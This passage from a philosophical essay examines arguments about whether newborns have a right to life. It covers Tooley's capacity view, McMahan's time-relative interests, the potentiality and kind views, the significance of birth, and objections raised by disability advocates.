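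The bioethicist Joona Räsänen, quoted in Symons's *The eternal return of the infanticide debate*, draws a different line, arguing that unconscious adults have been conscious before, while infants never have. The brain evidence makes this hard to maintain, since a newborn at term has very likely been conscious already. Räsänen could say instead that infants have never been self-aware, but he would then have to explain why a capacity someone had in the past should protect her now.

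In a harder case, Linda's illness has wiped out her memories, language and idea of herself, and she will recover only by relearning everything over several years. When she wakes, her mind is like a newborn's. Tooley's case of the reprogrammed adult suggests that the old Linda no longer exists, and that the woman in the bed has no right to life until she acquires a new sense of self. But most people would think killing her was murder.

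Defenders could accept that result, or they could say that Linda's earlier wishes still count, much as we respect the wishes of the dead. The second answer protects Linda without protecting newborns. But it protects her only because of what she used to want, and people who think killing her would be murder would probably think so even if she had never considered the matter.

### Babies and other animals

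An adult chimpanzee can do many things that a newborn cannot. If the right to life depends on present capacities, and some animals have a sense of themselves, those animals have a stronger claim to it than a newborn does.

For Tooley, the most disturbing consequence of his argument was that we might be "murdering innocent persons" in our everyday treatment of animals. Others accept this implication readily. *Debate*, a paper about resuscitating extremely premature babies, argues that killing a being is wrong because of its desires for its own future, and infers that great apes and dolphins have this kind of moral status. Singer challenges animal research by asking those who would experiment on animals for a large benefit whether they would do the same to orphaned humans with severe and irreversible brain damage.

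One answer to why we should treat infants better than animals is that, in many cases, we shouldn't, and should instead treat animals better than we do now. This answer is consistent, and the suffering of farm animals lends it some force, but it gives a firefighter no reason to save a newborn before a chimpanzee.

A second answer appeals to the effects on other people. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that newborns are not persons, but that infanticide is still wrong because it would weaken the kindness towards infants on which society depends. But that reason would be much weaker if a man found an abandoned baby in a remote place and killed her painlessly, and no one found out. Most people would think he had done something terrible to the baby herself.

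Opponents of the capacity view still need to explain the moral difference between a newborn and an animal with a richer mental life. Tooley argues that species alone cannot be the answer. He compares a rule that protects only members of our own species from being killed with a rule that forbids enslaving white people but allows enslaving black people. The comparison holds only if species, like skin colour, has no moral importance of its own, and many of his opponents think it does.

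### Organs and experiments

Philosophers once took an account of persons to be wrong if it implied that infanticide is permissible. This argument no longer persuades those who accept that implication, so Rodger and colleagues look for other consequences that even these philosophers would want to avoid.

When they wrote, about 6,500 people in the United Kingdom were waiting for an organ transplant, and about 400 died each year before receiving one. If an unwanted newborn has no right to life, and her organs could save several people who have one, it is hard to see why surgeons should not take them. By the same reasoning, researchers could perform invasive experiments on unwanted newborns under anaesthetic, since the babies would feel nothing and some medical research has enormous benefits.

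McMahan accepts part of this. He thinks the strength of a being's interest in living depends on how good its future would be and how closely its present mind is connected to its future mind. A newborn may have a wonderful life ahead of her, but she has no plans for it and will remember nothing of the present, so her interest in living is real but weak. McMahan also holds that only beings above a threshold of mental capacity are fully protected against being sacrificed for others, and that newborns fall below it. He concludes that it could be permissible to kill an orphaned newborn so that her organs save other children, though he admits to "significant misgivings and considerable unease". Rodger and colleagues see no reason why the same would not apply to babies whose living parents do not want them.

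Defenders of these theories can reply that newborns have an interest in not suffering, which rules out painful experiments for trivial purposes. But this interest does not rule out painless experiments, and Rodger and colleagues think that some pain might also be acceptable under these theories if the benefit were large enough.

Singer firmly opposes taking organs from infants. He and Deane Wells argued that society needs an attitude of care and protection towards babies for the sake of all its children. Rodger and colleagues answer that people who accepted Singer's distinction could still protect older children while using newborns. They also ask why the same attitude does not forbid killing disabled infants. Singer could reply that people's feelings about newborns and older children are not so separate, and that a nurse who helped take one baby's organs might care less tenderly for the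 next. That seems likely, but it makes the wrong done to the first baby depend on how the nurse treats the second.

A capacity theorist could also treat killing a baby and using it as separate questions. Tooley's five steps concern only the right to life, so they leave room for a rule against using a baby as a source of spare parts. But the theorist would have to explain what that rule rests on. If it rests on something newborns already have, a critic will ask why that does not also protect their lives, and whether it protects pigs.

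The objection assumes we are more certain that these acts are wrong than that the theory is right. Tooley distrusted such reactions and suspected that the horror of infanticide was a taboo, like earlier generations' horror of masturbation. But he relied on intuitions too, such as those about the reprogrammed adult. Rodger and colleagues quote McMahan's own doubt that a theory with no basis in our intuitions could count as a moral theory. The examples give strong reason to reject the idea that others may use a baby for their own purposes if she has no right to life. They are a weaker objection to a view that denies her that right but gives another firm reason to protect her.

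### Disability

Many of the fiercest objections to Singer have come from disabled people. In 2015 a philosophy conference in Germany withdrew its invitation to him after he discussed his views on infanticide in a Zürich newspaper, and activists called for him to resign from Princeton. *Disability activists call for Peter Singer's resignation* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), a biologist's report on these events, describes Singer's position as much more nuanced than his critics claimed.

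Harriet McBryde Johnson, an American lawyer and disability-rights activist born with a muscle-wasting disease, debated Singer in South Carolina in 2001 and at Princeton in 2002, then described the encounters in The New York Times Magazine in 2003. On Singer's view, her parents should have had the option of ending her life when she was a newborn. Johnson argued that a disability does not predict how good a life will be, and that she and others like her had built satisfying lives within constraints nobody would choose. She also rejected the idea that parents could make up for the death of a disabled baby by having another child with better prospects, because people are not interchangeable.

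Johnson asked Singer about mixed-race babies, who she believed were almost as hard to place for adoption as disabled ones. He agreed that it would be horrible to kill them for that reason. He thought a preference based on race was unreasonable, but that it was reasonable to prefer a child without a disability because he believed disability makes a person worse off, which Johnson disputed.

Her challenge is serious for anyone who would let parents and doctors judge a newborn's prospects, because they may know little about how disabled people live and a baby cannot correct them. Giubilini and Minerva acknowledged that people with Down's syndrome are often reported to be happy, and based their case on the burden to families instead. This let them avoid a doubtful claim about the child's happiness, but they had to give up the idea that death would be for the child's own good.

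The capacity view denies a right to life to all newborns, so it does not itself single out disabled babies. Tooley's five steps could still hold even if Johnson was right about everything. But they also deny that right to people whose cognitive disabilities are so severe that they never acquire a concept of themselves, as a typical newborn does within a few years. Warren wrote in 1973 that humans with no appreciable mental capacity "are not and presumably never will be people". For many disability advocates, and for parents who have cared for such a child for thirty years, this is reason enough to reject the theory.

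### What a newborn is still owed

Even if the two-day-old girl has no right to life, she would still have other claims. Tooley thought that even a newborn kitten has a right not to be tortured, because wanting a pain to stop requires no idea of a lasting self. By the same reasoning, the girl has a claim against needless pain from the heel prick. Giubilini and Minerva also accepted that newborns have a right not to have pain inflicted on them.

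Some defenders of this view also think a newborn has an interest in staying alive. McMahan considers this interest weak and thinks other interests can outweigh it, while Warren argues that a newborn's closeness to being a person makes killing her hard to justify. On either account, it would be wrong for a parent to kill her for a trivial reason, even if nobody else cared about her.

A newborn also has a claim against injuries that will affect her later. Giubilini and Minerva allow that a woman who takes drugs during pregnancy can harm the person her fetus becomes. The same must be true of a doctor who carelessly gives a newborn a drug that destroys her hearing. The deaf woman she becomes can complain about what he did. If he had painlessly killed her as a baby, nobody would be left to complain, so on their view he would have wronged her less by killing her than by making her deaf.

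Defenders can draw a parallel with decisions about conception. A woman does wrong if she knowingly conceives while taking a medicine that will damage her child's hearing, but she wrongs no child by deciding not to conceive. If she doesn't conceive, though, there is no child, whereas the girl in the cot already exists and can probably feel the nurse's hand on her foot.

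## Does it count that a baby will grow up?

The two-day-old girl cannot reason or make plans, but if she stays healthy she will do both within a few years, while a newborn kitten never will. Many people think this is why her life matters more than the kitten's, although neither can do much today.

Some philosophers argue that the girl has a right to life now because she will develop the abilities that give adults that right. Others argue that killing her is wrong because it would take away decades of life that she would have enjoyed. Still others argue that she is already a person, because she belongs to a kind of being whose members are all persons.

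### The argument from potential

In its plainest form, the argument has three steps:

1. Adults have a right to life because they have some ability, such as reasoning or seeing themselves as lasting through time.
2. A being that will develop this ability in the normal course of growing up already has the same right.
3. A healthy newborn will develop it, so she has a right to life.

Tooley calls the second step the potentiality principle. He points out that its defenders don't have to say which ability matters. They need only assume that normal adults have it and that normal babies will develop it.

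The standard objection is that someone who may hold a right in the future does not hold it yet. Chan (2019), in *The Moral Status of Infants and Fetuses*, gives the example of Donald Trump, who before 2016 had the potential to become president but did not have a president's rights.

This shows only that potential does not always give someone a right. Chan replies that people have a right to health insurance because they could fall ill, not because they already are. But a healthy adult who wants insurance can already hold rights, and the question about the girl is whether she can hold this one. Chan also borrows a better reply from Manninen, that nobody needs presidential powers to live well, whereas a baby without basic moral rights can lose everything. Potential might therefore support basic rights without supporting claims to high office. But a mouse would also benefit from a right to life,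 so the benefit alone cannot show who has one.

Defenders must also say what counts as potential. If a baby has it only when she will in fact grow up to reason, then a baby whose heart disease will kill her at two has none, yet it seems wrong to protect her less than a healthy baby. If anything that could reason one day has potential, then dogs might have it too, since gene therapy might make them rational. A sperm and an egg in a laboratory dish might also qualify.

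### Tooley's kitten

Tooley attacked the potentiality principle with an imaginary drug. An injection of it into a newborn kitten's brain would make the kitten grow into a cat that could think and use language like an adult human. He argues as follows:

1. The grown cat would have the same right to life as an adult human.
2. It would not be seriously wrong to leave a newborn kitten without the injection and kill it instead.
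3. If it is not seriously wrong to refrain from starting a process, it is not seriously wrong to stop the process before it reaches its result. So if someone injects a kitten by accident, it is not seriously wrong to kill the kitten before it can think.
4. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human fetus or newborn. If potential does not protect the kitten, it does not protect them either.

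The third step depends on what Tooley calls the moral symmetry principle, which applies only when the motive is the same and acting would take very little effort. He supports it with the case of Jones, who wants Smith dead. Jones might shoot Smith, or he might notice that a bomb is about to kill Smith and keep quiet, pleased to avoid the trouble of killing him. Tooley thinks Jones behaves equally badly either way.

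That seems right, but Smith has a right to life in both versions. The kitten's case is different if the injection gives the kitten a claim it lacked before. Tooley's principle covers only processes in which only the final result matters morally, and a defender of potential can deny that this is true of a kitten already on its way to thinking. Suppose one couple decide not to conceive because a child would be expensive, and another couple kill their newborn for the same reason. Hardly anyone thinks the couples acted equally badly. Tooley would answer that he is questioning this very reaction to infanticide.

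Defenders of potential must still either accept that killing the injected kitten would be as wrong as killing a baby, or explain why a baby's potential is different.

### Growing up and being changed from outside

In *Infanticide and moral consistency*, McMahan (2013) describes telling his students about experiments in which some chimpanzees, trained intensively from birth to age ten, reached the mental level of a four-year-old child. He asks whether these chimpanzees had the moral status of a human being all along, and students tend to say that a chimpanzee would have to develop the abilities first. He then admits that he invented the experiments. He concludes that people don't find potential alone very important when it belongs to an animal and nobody will develop it.

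One possible explanation is that a baby's abilities develop from within, while the chimpanzees' would come from training and the kitten's from a drug. But babies also need years of care and conversation, and some need a drug. A heel prick like the girl's can reveal an underactive thyroid, which can cause severe intellectual disability unless the baby takes a daily hormone. Few people would think that such a baby matters less because her ability to reason will depend on medicine.

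David and Rose Hershenov base the distinction on health instead. In *If Abortion, then Infanticide* (2017), they argue that every living thing has an interest in its own healthy development, whether or not it is aware of that interest, just as eating vegetables is in a child's interest even if he doesn't care about them. A baby who never learns to reason because she lacked the hormone has missed out on health, while a kitten that never learns to reason is still healthy. This explains why most people would give the only dose of a drug that could produce a thinking mind to a baby with a severe brain abnormality before a kitten.

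The Hershenovs accept that even a blade of grass has an interest in healthy growth. They give that interest little weight because the grass has little to lose, whereas a human being can lose a life of thought, love and friendship.

The Hershenovs' account fits many people's reactions, but it depends heavily on what is normal for a species. Suppose the accidentally injected kitten is one day away from its first thoughts about its own future. Thinking is not part of a kitten's healthy development, so on their account the kitten has no interest in learning to think. Killing it that day would then be little worse than killing any other kitten, which is hard to believe when it would have been able to object to its death within a week.

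### A future like ours

In *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), the philosopher Don Marquis begins by asking why it is wrong to kill an adult. He argues that killing takes away the victim's future, with all the experiences, activities and relationships she would have valued. A healthy newborn has a future like that too, so killing her is wrong for the same reason. The argument does not depend on the claim that potential holders of a right already hold it, because a newborn who died today would lose her own future.

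Chan objects that killing a 90-year-old is as wrong as killing an 18-year-old, although the 18-year-old loses far more. A supporter of Marquis can reply that losing a valuable future is enough to make killing gravely wrong, even if the wrong does not grow with every year lost. But this reply works less well for a dying man who will spend his one remaining day in bed, because killing him still seems seriously wrong and the loss of that day can hardly be the main reason.

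McMahan also objects that if the badness of death depended only on the amount of good life lost, the worst time to die would be immediately after beginning to exist. On this view, if we begin to exist at conception, destroying a sperm and an egg just before they joined would harm nobody, but destroying the fertilised egg a moment later would inflict the greatest loss anyone can suffer. McMahan adds that about two-thirds of conceptions end in natural death before birth, yet even the richest scientific nations spend very little of their medical research money on preventing these deaths. This spending reflects what people believe, but they could be wrong, as many doctors once were about pain in newborns.

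### Discounting a future by how closely it is linked to the present

McMahan bases his claim that a newborn has only a weak interest in her future on an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which McMahan retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. A surgeon transplants the two halves of a dying man's brain into two different bodies, and both patients wake with his memories and plans. The man can't be both patients, because they are two people, but he has kept most of what he wanted from survival. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is being linked to a future mind through memories, intentions, beliefs and character. These links can be strong or weak.

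On this account, the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit is and how strongly her mind now is linked to her mind then. Suppose the girl would have 80 more years of good life and a 20-year-old woman would have 60. These numbers and the ones below are invented, and multiplying them is a simplification. The link is scored from 0, for no connection to those years, to 1, for a complete connection. The woman's link is 0.8 because she has memories, friends and plans that she will carry with her.

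| Who would die | Good years lost | Link to those years | Interest in living |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 60 | 0.8 | 48 |
| Newborn | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Newborn | 80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Newborn | 80 | 0.2 | 16 |
| Newborn | 80 | 0.6 | 48 |
| Newborn | 80 | 1 | 80 |

With a link of 0.05, the girl's interest in living is one-twelfth as strong as the woman's. The two interests would be equal if the girl's link were 0.6. If both had a link of 1, only the number of years would count, and the girl would lose more, 80 years against the woman's 60.

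Links normally weaken over time, so a fuller calculation would give each future year its own figure. A child's links to her future also grow stronger quickly after birth. A two-year-old with 78 years ahead and a link of 0.3 would have an interest of about 23, so her death would be worse for her than the newborn's, even though she would lose less time. Most people think the death of an older child is worse than that of a newborn, and the death of a newborn worse than that of a fetus, and McMahan counts this in favour of his account.

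He also uses the account to explain why killing a baby is normally worse than killing an animal, since the baby loses a longer and better life. This result depends more on the numbers, and nobody knows how to measure the links. If an adult chimpanzee has 30 more years, each half as good as a human one, and a link of 0.1, its interest is 1.5, well below the girl's 4. But an adult chimpanzee may remember and plan more than a newborn does, and with a link of 0.3 its interest would be 4.5, more than the girl's.

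The discount applies mainly to distant benefits. McMahan thinks a man about to lose all his memories would still have reason to fear torture immediately afterwards, because his consciousness would continue without a break. The same continuity gives the girl an interest in avoiding the pain of the lancet, even if she has only a weak interest in what happens to her at 40.

Injuries are harder for the account to explain. If a baby has only a weak interest in her distant future, she has only a weak interest in avoiding an injury that will make it worse. McMahan once answered that the injury is wrong because it will frustrate the strong interests she has later. He now thinks that answer fails in many cases. He imagines a woman who ignores medical advice during pregnancy and then has a daughter with spina bifida, a serious spinal condition. As an adult, the daughter loves a partner, children and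 friends she would not have had without the condition. A life without it would not have served her actual interests better, yet her mother still seems to have done something wrong.

### McMahan's conclusion about infanticide

McMahan thinks that besides considering a victim's interests, we must respect persons as individuals with rights, which is why it is wrong to kill the man with one day left. Newborns fall below his threshold for this kind of respect, so on his view the objection to killing one is mainly the harm to her.

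McMahan concludes that killing an infant is generally much worse than killing a chimpanzee, and that there is seldom a good enough reason to do it. A baby need not impose a grave burden on any particular person, because others can share her care. But he disagrees with most people's view that the ban on infanticide has virtually no exceptions. When a reviewer said that even considering the question showed "evil thoughts", McMahan replied that he "had to concede" that his claims about fetuses could justify infanticide in certain cases. He had already admitted his unease about killing an orphaned newborn to save several other children. In 2013 he wrote that people who question the ban usually share the intuition that killing an infant must be wrong, but cannot reconcile it with their other beliefs.

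McMahan thinks many people's beliefs about infants are less settled than they suppose. A hospital ethics committee once consulted him about a fetus with Down's syndrome and a heart condition that would be fatal within the first year without major surgery. The parents opposed abortion but wanted to refuse the surgery, and the rest of the committee agreed. McMahan pointed out that nobody would have agreed if the child had been a year or two old when doctors found the condition. He takes this as evidence that people give infants a lower moral status than older children.

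But he also told the committee that nobody would have agreed if the baby had not had Down's syndrome. So her age alone does not explain the decision, and prejudice against disabled people may explain much of it.

### The kind view

Defenders of the kind view, including the philosophers John Finnis, Robert George, Patrick Lee and Christopher Kaczor, think McMahan's starting point is wrong. They think the girl is a person who has not grown up yet, rather than someone on her way to becoming a person.

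In a talk published by Public Discourse (2010), Finnis explains this with the idea of a "radical capacity". An adult who knows French can speak it whenever she likes, while a baby has only the capacity to develop the ability to learn a language. Finnis thinks that even an early embryo has this deeper capacity and needs only time and nourishment. He says that we recognise moral status rather than grant it, and that we all have it equally because we share the same nature. He argues that anyone who ties it to developed abilities must rank some animals above healthy babies and people with profound disabilities. In *Is the Pro-Choice Position on Infanticide “Madness”?* (2013), George calls support for infanticide "moral madness" and insists that people should say so.

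Finnis borrows an example from Lee that resembles the case of Linda, whose illness wiped out her memories. He imagines having a brain tumour that doctors can cure only by an operation that would wipe out his memories too, though he could build up new ones after nine months of unconsciousness. Finnis thinks he would be the same person throughout, with the same right to life. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who chaired the discussion, said that the patient would no longer be Finnis.

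The case is awkward for McMahan's account of interests, which implies that Finnis would have little reason to want the cure because he would have almost no mental links to his life after the operation. Many patients would want it anyway. McMahan could say that killing Finnis before the operation would still be wrong because he is a person whom others must respect, but this does not protect the patient who wakes up with a newborn's mind.

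The example gives the kind view less support against the potentiality view, because the patient will learn to reason again. To tell the two views apart, we need an example of a human being who never will.

### Babies who will never reason

In anencephaly, the cerebral hemispheres never develop, and the baby usually dies within days. An account based on a baby's actual prospects gives her no protection. The kind view gives her the same moral status as any other child, because she is human.

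McMahan asks what her capacity for reason could consist of. One answer is that she has the genes for a normal brain but something has blocked their effect. In response, McMahan imagines a human baby without those genes, who would lack even the blocked capacity. Finnis describes the radical capacity as written into the embryo's molecules and cells, so he would have to say whether such a baby has it. If every human being has it whatever their genes and brain are like, then saying that someone has this capacity adds nothing to saying that they are human.

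Many people do not give anencephalic babies full protection. In 1995 the American Medical Association endorsed taking organs from them while they were still alive, if this could save other children, but reversed itself under pressure from religious organisations. McMahan assumes that these babies can never be conscious, but that is less certain if feeling depends on the brainstem, as Sal-Sarria and colleagues think. The association's original position may therefore have allowed doctors to harm babies who could feel.

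Chan tries to explain why a human baby's nature should matter even if the baby never learns to reason. She draws on the philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought that living things can do well or badly by the standards of their own kind. Disease is bad for a plant whatever a gardener wants from it. For human beings, Chan argues, doing well means living by reason, so it is good for a baby to develop reason and bad for her not to. It is not bad for a dog never to reason, because reasoning is not part of doing well as a dog. A sperm cannot do well for its own sake because it is only part of a man, which removes the problem of the laboratory dish.

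Foot's idea explains well why losing the ability to reason is a misfortune for a human being but not for a dog. It is less clear why the idea should give anyone a right to life. Chan accepts that a plant can do well or badly without mattering morally, so she needs a further reason to move from what is good for a baby to what other people owe the baby.

Chan also admits that, on her account, adults with severe cognitive disabilities keep their rights but fail to live in the way that is best for human beings. She considers comparing them to Japanese pottery repaired with gold, where the cracks become part of the pot's beauty. She rejects the comparison because the repaired pot can still serve its purpose, while her account makes reason the main purpose of a human life. Many disabled people and their families would dispute the claim that such lives fall short, even though Chan grants them full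 rights.

### Does the kind view favour our own species?

Like Tooley, Singer compares favouring our own species with racism. The charge applies most clearly to the view that only human beings can have a right to life. Newer versions of the kind view avoid this by including any rational being and any member of a species whose members are typically rational. A Martian who could reason would qualify, and so would a Martian baby if Martians typically could reason.

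McMahan tests these views by imagining chimpanzee embryos in which scientists replace more and more of the distinctively chimpanzee genes with human ones. One resulting adult has very few human genes, but they include those that build a human brain, so it looks like a chimpanzee and thinks like a human being. Another's genes are almost all human, but it has a chimpanzee's brain, so it looks human and has the mind of an unusually dull chimpanzee.

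If only members of our species had full moral status, the thinker would lack it and the one with the chimpanzee's mind would have it. The newer versions protect both. McMahan finds this coherent but arbitrary, because self-consciousness lets someone care about the life she would lose, and having human parents or a human genome does nothing comparable. Kumar replies in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human* that species membership can matter in more plausible ways than McMahan allows.

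A defender of the kind view might say that the second adult is not truly human because it lacks a rational nature. But some disabled people can reason no better, and the defender insists that they have that nature. The second adult and these disabled people would then differ in their ancestry or genes, which is what the charge of favouritism is about.

### Do fetuses and newborns stand or fall together?

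The kind view protects embryos as well as newborns, and so do most arguments from potential. Marquis intended his argument to do this. Many people who want to protect newborns but allow abortion therefore look for something that a newborn has and a fetus lacks.

The Hershenovs argue that they will not find it. In their view, every major defence of abortion would also justify infanticide, and since infanticide is wrong, the defences must fail. They test each one with an imagined case:

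- **Survival outside the womb.** A mother lives in an isolated place, and her newborn can digest only her milk. The baby cannot survive without her body, but she may not kill it.
- **Consciousness.** A doctor has one dose of a life-saving drug and two fetuses to treat. One became faintly conscious yesterday and the other will do so tomorrow. The Hershenovs think the doctor might as well toss a coin.
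- **The burden on a woman's body.** A tornado drops a stranger's newborn onto a man's lap on a collapsing roof. If they fall as they are, he will cushion the baby and suffer as much as he would from a pregnancy and birth. He can escape unhurt by turning so that the baby hits the ground first and dies. The Hershenovs think he may not turn.

The cases are not equally convincing. A day of faint consciousness is almost nothing, so we can learn little from the coin toss about how a newborn differs from an embryo with no brain. Chan notes that most people would save an infant from a burning building before a fertilised egg in a dish. She thinks both have a right to life, but that infants have a further claim to our kindness because they can feel. The man on the roof is a closer parallel to a pregnant woman. But a defender of abortion might deny that anyone must let another person use their body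 for nine months, whatever they would owe in a sudden fall.

The parallel is strongest between a premature baby and a fetus of the same age. Many people would let a woman end a pregnancy in the sixth month to spare herself a lifetime of moderate chronic pain. McMahan compares her with a scientist who is snowed in with her premature newborn. The baby has a virus that would leave the scientist with the same pain, and she can avoid infection only by putting the baby out in the cold. Almost nobody thinks that would be permissible, although the baby may be no more developed than the fetus.

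Coady (2013), in *The common premise for uncommon conclusions*, points out that many supporters and opponents of infanticide agree that fetuses and newborns have the same status. Tooley, Giubilini and Minerva conclude that neither has a right to life, while the Hershenovs and Finnis conclude that both must be protected. Rini observes that equal status could just as well lead someone to oppose abortion as to accept infanticide.

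The choice then depends on which belief is more secure. McMahan accepts that we should begin by trusting the belief that infanticide is wrong, because it is more widespread and more stable across cultures than the belief that a woman may abort a fetus that could survive outside her. Someone who begins there need not oppose all abortion. Chan, who thinks fetuses have rights from conception, leaves open whether a woman's right to control her body sometimes outweighs those rights.

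## Can birth and other people's care make a baby a person?

The two-day-old girl is hardly more developed than she was a week ago, inside her mother. Yet many people who would allow a late abortion in some circumstances would call it murder to kill her now. They can consistently hold both beliefs only if something about birth, or about what other people do for a baby afterwards, makes such a difference.

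### Why birth looks arbitrary

*The Moral Significance of Birth* (Warren, 1989) quotes the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who called birth "a shallow and arbitrary criterion of moral standing". A newborn has the same size, shape and abilities as she had just before birth. Sumner based moral standing on sentience, which he thought begins in the second trimester, so on his view a fetus gains moral standing before birth. Tooley requires a concept of oneself, which he thinks develops only after birth.

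Birth may change more than Sumner allowed. Warren suggests in a note that birth might be a kind of awakening, and the neuroscientist Koch later suggested something similar. But adults do not gain a right to life by waking up, so awakening cannot easily explain why a baby would gain one at birth.

Warren thinks birth looks arbitrary because of two assumptions that philosophers rarely defend. One is that only facts about an individual herself, such as what she can feel or think, can give her basic rights. The other is that a single feature separates everything with rights from everything without them. Warren rejects both, and thinks relationships matter as well as sentience and self-awareness.

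### Two bodies instead of one

Before birth, nobody can do anything for a fetus without doing something to the woman who carries it. Warren describes the case of Angie Carder, a pregnant woman with cancer who died in Washington in June 1987. Carder, her family and her doctors all opposed a caesarean, since the doctors thought she was probably too weak to survive it and the fetus was too undeveloped to live. The hospital's administrators got a court order for the operation anyway, and Carder and the baby both died soon afterwards. Warren points out that the law could not have forced a parent to have surgery to save a child who had already been born.

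Warren concludes that a fetus cannot have the same legal rights as the pregnant woman without taking away some of hers. She puts the woman first because the woman is already a thinking, self-aware member of a community. That conflict ends at birth because anyone can feed a newborn, as Manninen also pointed out.

This is a good reason for the law to treat birth as a boundary, but it shows only that protecting a baby burdens her mother less after birth. Protecting a mouse is also a small burden, so Warren still needs a reason to protect the baby at all.

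Warren finds the moral significance of birth in the baby's entry into social life. People can now see the baby, hold her and get to know her, and she responds to them. Warren concedes that a newborn may have no feature of her own that gives her a stronger right to life than a fetus has just before birth. But she thinks it appropriate to treat the newborn "as if" she had one, because people care deeply about babies and can protect them without intolerable burdens.

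The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes treating a being as if it had full moral status from the being actually having it. Adults' love for babies is a reason to treat a baby as if she had that status, since it protects her for the adults' sake. Warren continued to allow, as she had in her 1982 postscript, that infanticide could be the lesser evil for parents with no better option. In a later book, which Furlan quotes, she called a "tolerant attitude towards early infanticide" kinder than persecuting such parents. A desperate mother may well deserve mercy, but Warren's argument does little to explain why the killing would still wrong the baby.

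Christopher Bobier and Adam Omelianchuk, writing in the Journal of Medical Ethics, raise a dilemma for anyone who relies on birth to explain why infanticide is wrong. Many people who condemn infanticide also think it wrong to abort a healthy fetus late in pregnancy without a medical reason. Birth cannot explain that belief, because the fetus has not been born. If something else explains it, the same thing probably explains why killing a newborn is wrong, and birth is not needed as an explanation. Warren can partly answer this, since she thinks late fetuses already have substantial moral standing and that birth adds to it, but she then has to say how much it adds.

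### Do newborns copy faces?

José Luis Bermúdez defended the importance of birth differently in 1996. He argued that newborns have a primitive form of self-awareness that is possible only after birth. His evidence was that they seem to copy faces, which a fetus can't do because it has nobody to copy. If an adult pokes out his tongue and a newborn does the same, she has matched a tongue she can see to one she can only feel. That suggests she has some sense of herself as distinct from the adult and yet like him.

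According to Bermúdez, contact with other people triggers a new ability in the baby, and that ability, not the relationship itself, gives her moral status (Porter 2012, *The Moral Status of Babies and Our Obligations to Them*).

Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies two to three weeks old copied an adult's facial gestures. In 1983 they reported the same in babies less than three days old, the youngest 42 minutes old. But babies often poke out their tongues when something interests them. To show that a baby is copying, researchers must find that she does it more after seeing a tongue than after seeing something else.

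Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2016. They showed 106 babies nine gestures and other human actions, as well as two objects, at one, three, six and nine weeks old. The babies were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing something else as after seeing that gesture, so the study found no imitation.

Meltzoff and other researchers replied in 2018 that flaws in the design could have hidden the effect. They reanalysed the data and found that the babies did copy tongue-poking. Oostenbroek's team rejected these criticisms. In 2021 Jacqueline Davis and colleagues combined 336 results from 33 groups of babies. On average the babies did imitate, but the results varied widely. None of 13 differences in method explained the variation, although it was linked to which researchers had done the work. Davis and colleagues concluded that some laboratories may be better at eliciting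 a real effect, or that there may be no effect and the researchers' flexible choices may have produced the positive results.

Bermúdez's argument therefore rests on a finding that may not be real. The philosopher Talia Welsh argued in 2006 that even if newborns do imitate, this does not prove that they are aware of themselves. *Infant imitation and the self* defends the link between imitation and self-awareness by treating a baby's image of her body as a practical skill that requires no thought about herself. That makes it easier to believe that newborns have this kind of self-awareness, but harder to see why it should give them a right to life when many pets have at least as much sense of their own bodies. A baby born blind can't copy faces, and few people think her life matters less.

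Porter adds that Bermúdez has not ruled out that a fetus could develop the same ability. A fetus cannot watch a face, but it can touch its own face and feel the difference between that and touching the wall of the womb.

### Raising a baby as a future person

A young baby and a grown dog can do roughly the same things unaided. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum argue that the baby's activities are still worth more because of what they can be part of.

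They compare a baby to a beginner at the piano, who slowly presses the right keys in order to learn to play and is already playing, though incompletely. A baby cannot aim at learning to reason, but a parent can have that aim for her. When a father smiles, waits for his daughter to smile back and smiles again, she is following a simple rule. On this account she is already reasoning, though incompletely. A dog that plays a similar game is not reasoning, because its owner cannot reasonably hope that the game will lead to reasoning.

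A neglected baby has the same status as one who is well cared for, because she needs only the capacity to take part in her upbringing. She can have that capacity even if no one is actually raising her, just as someone can be able to play squash without having an opponent.

The account also covers many children who will never be able to reason. Their parents cannot expect to teach them this, but Jaworska and Tannenbaum think the parents can still let that aim guide them to the next best thing. Their reason is that reasoning is part of a good human life, whereas a dog can live a perfectly good life without it.

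Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, test this view with an imagined child called Anomaly. She has human parents and looks like any other baby, but a mutation has made her the first member of a new species, whose members never develop beyond the mental level of a two-year-old. Reasoning is not part of a good life for her species, so on this view Anomaly would have a lower status than a human child with the same abilities.

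Jaworska and Tannenbaum might say instead that what is good for a child depends on her own genetic potential. But then a child with a disability caused by a developmental problem would matter more morally than a child with the same disability caused by a faulty gene. Timmerman and Fischer also imagine a scientist who edits a puppy's genes so that it could grow up to reason, but soon changes her mind and edits them back. If lost potential protects the first child, it is hard to see why it would not protect the puppy.

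These objections mostly concern children who will never reason. The account works better for a healthy newborn, though a two-day-old can at most hold someone's gaze or settle when she hears a voice. Smiling games usually begin at around six weeks. According to the encyclopedia entry, the account also explains why a baby has a higher status than a dog but does not show that her status is as high as an adult's.

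### A family's care for Carla

In *What Child Is This?*, the philosopher Hilde Lindemann writes about her sister Carla, who was born in the early 1950s with hydrocephaly, a build-up of fluid that presses on the brain. Carla could not lift her head, swallow or grasp anything, and Lindemann does not remember her ever smiling. Carla died at 18 months, when Lindemann was six.

Carla fails nearly every philosopher's test of personhood, but her family had no doubt she was a person. Lindemann argues they were right, because personhood is a practice people share. It has four parts: someone has feelings or other mental states, her body expresses them, other people recognise what it expresses, and they respond to her accordingly. Adults usually help to sustain their own personhood, but a family can do most of this for a baby, which Lindemann calls "holding" her in personhood.

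Part of the work is telling stories about who the baby is. Lindemann once carried Carla downstairs to join their mother and a visitor, because she thought of Carla as a playmate. Their mother, alarmed, saw a terribly sick little girl. Lindemann thinks both views were true to who Carla was, but that families cannot invent whatever they like. If their father had told himself that Carla was just a little slow, he would have been wrong.

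Carla could look at people and be comforted, which gave her family something to respond to. Lindemann thinks babies with anencephaly have no mental states and cannot be held in personhood. She thinks fetuses cannot be either, because nobody can see them well enough to respond, though she expects better scans to change this. It seems odd that a clearer picture could help make a fetus a person when the fetus itself has not changed.

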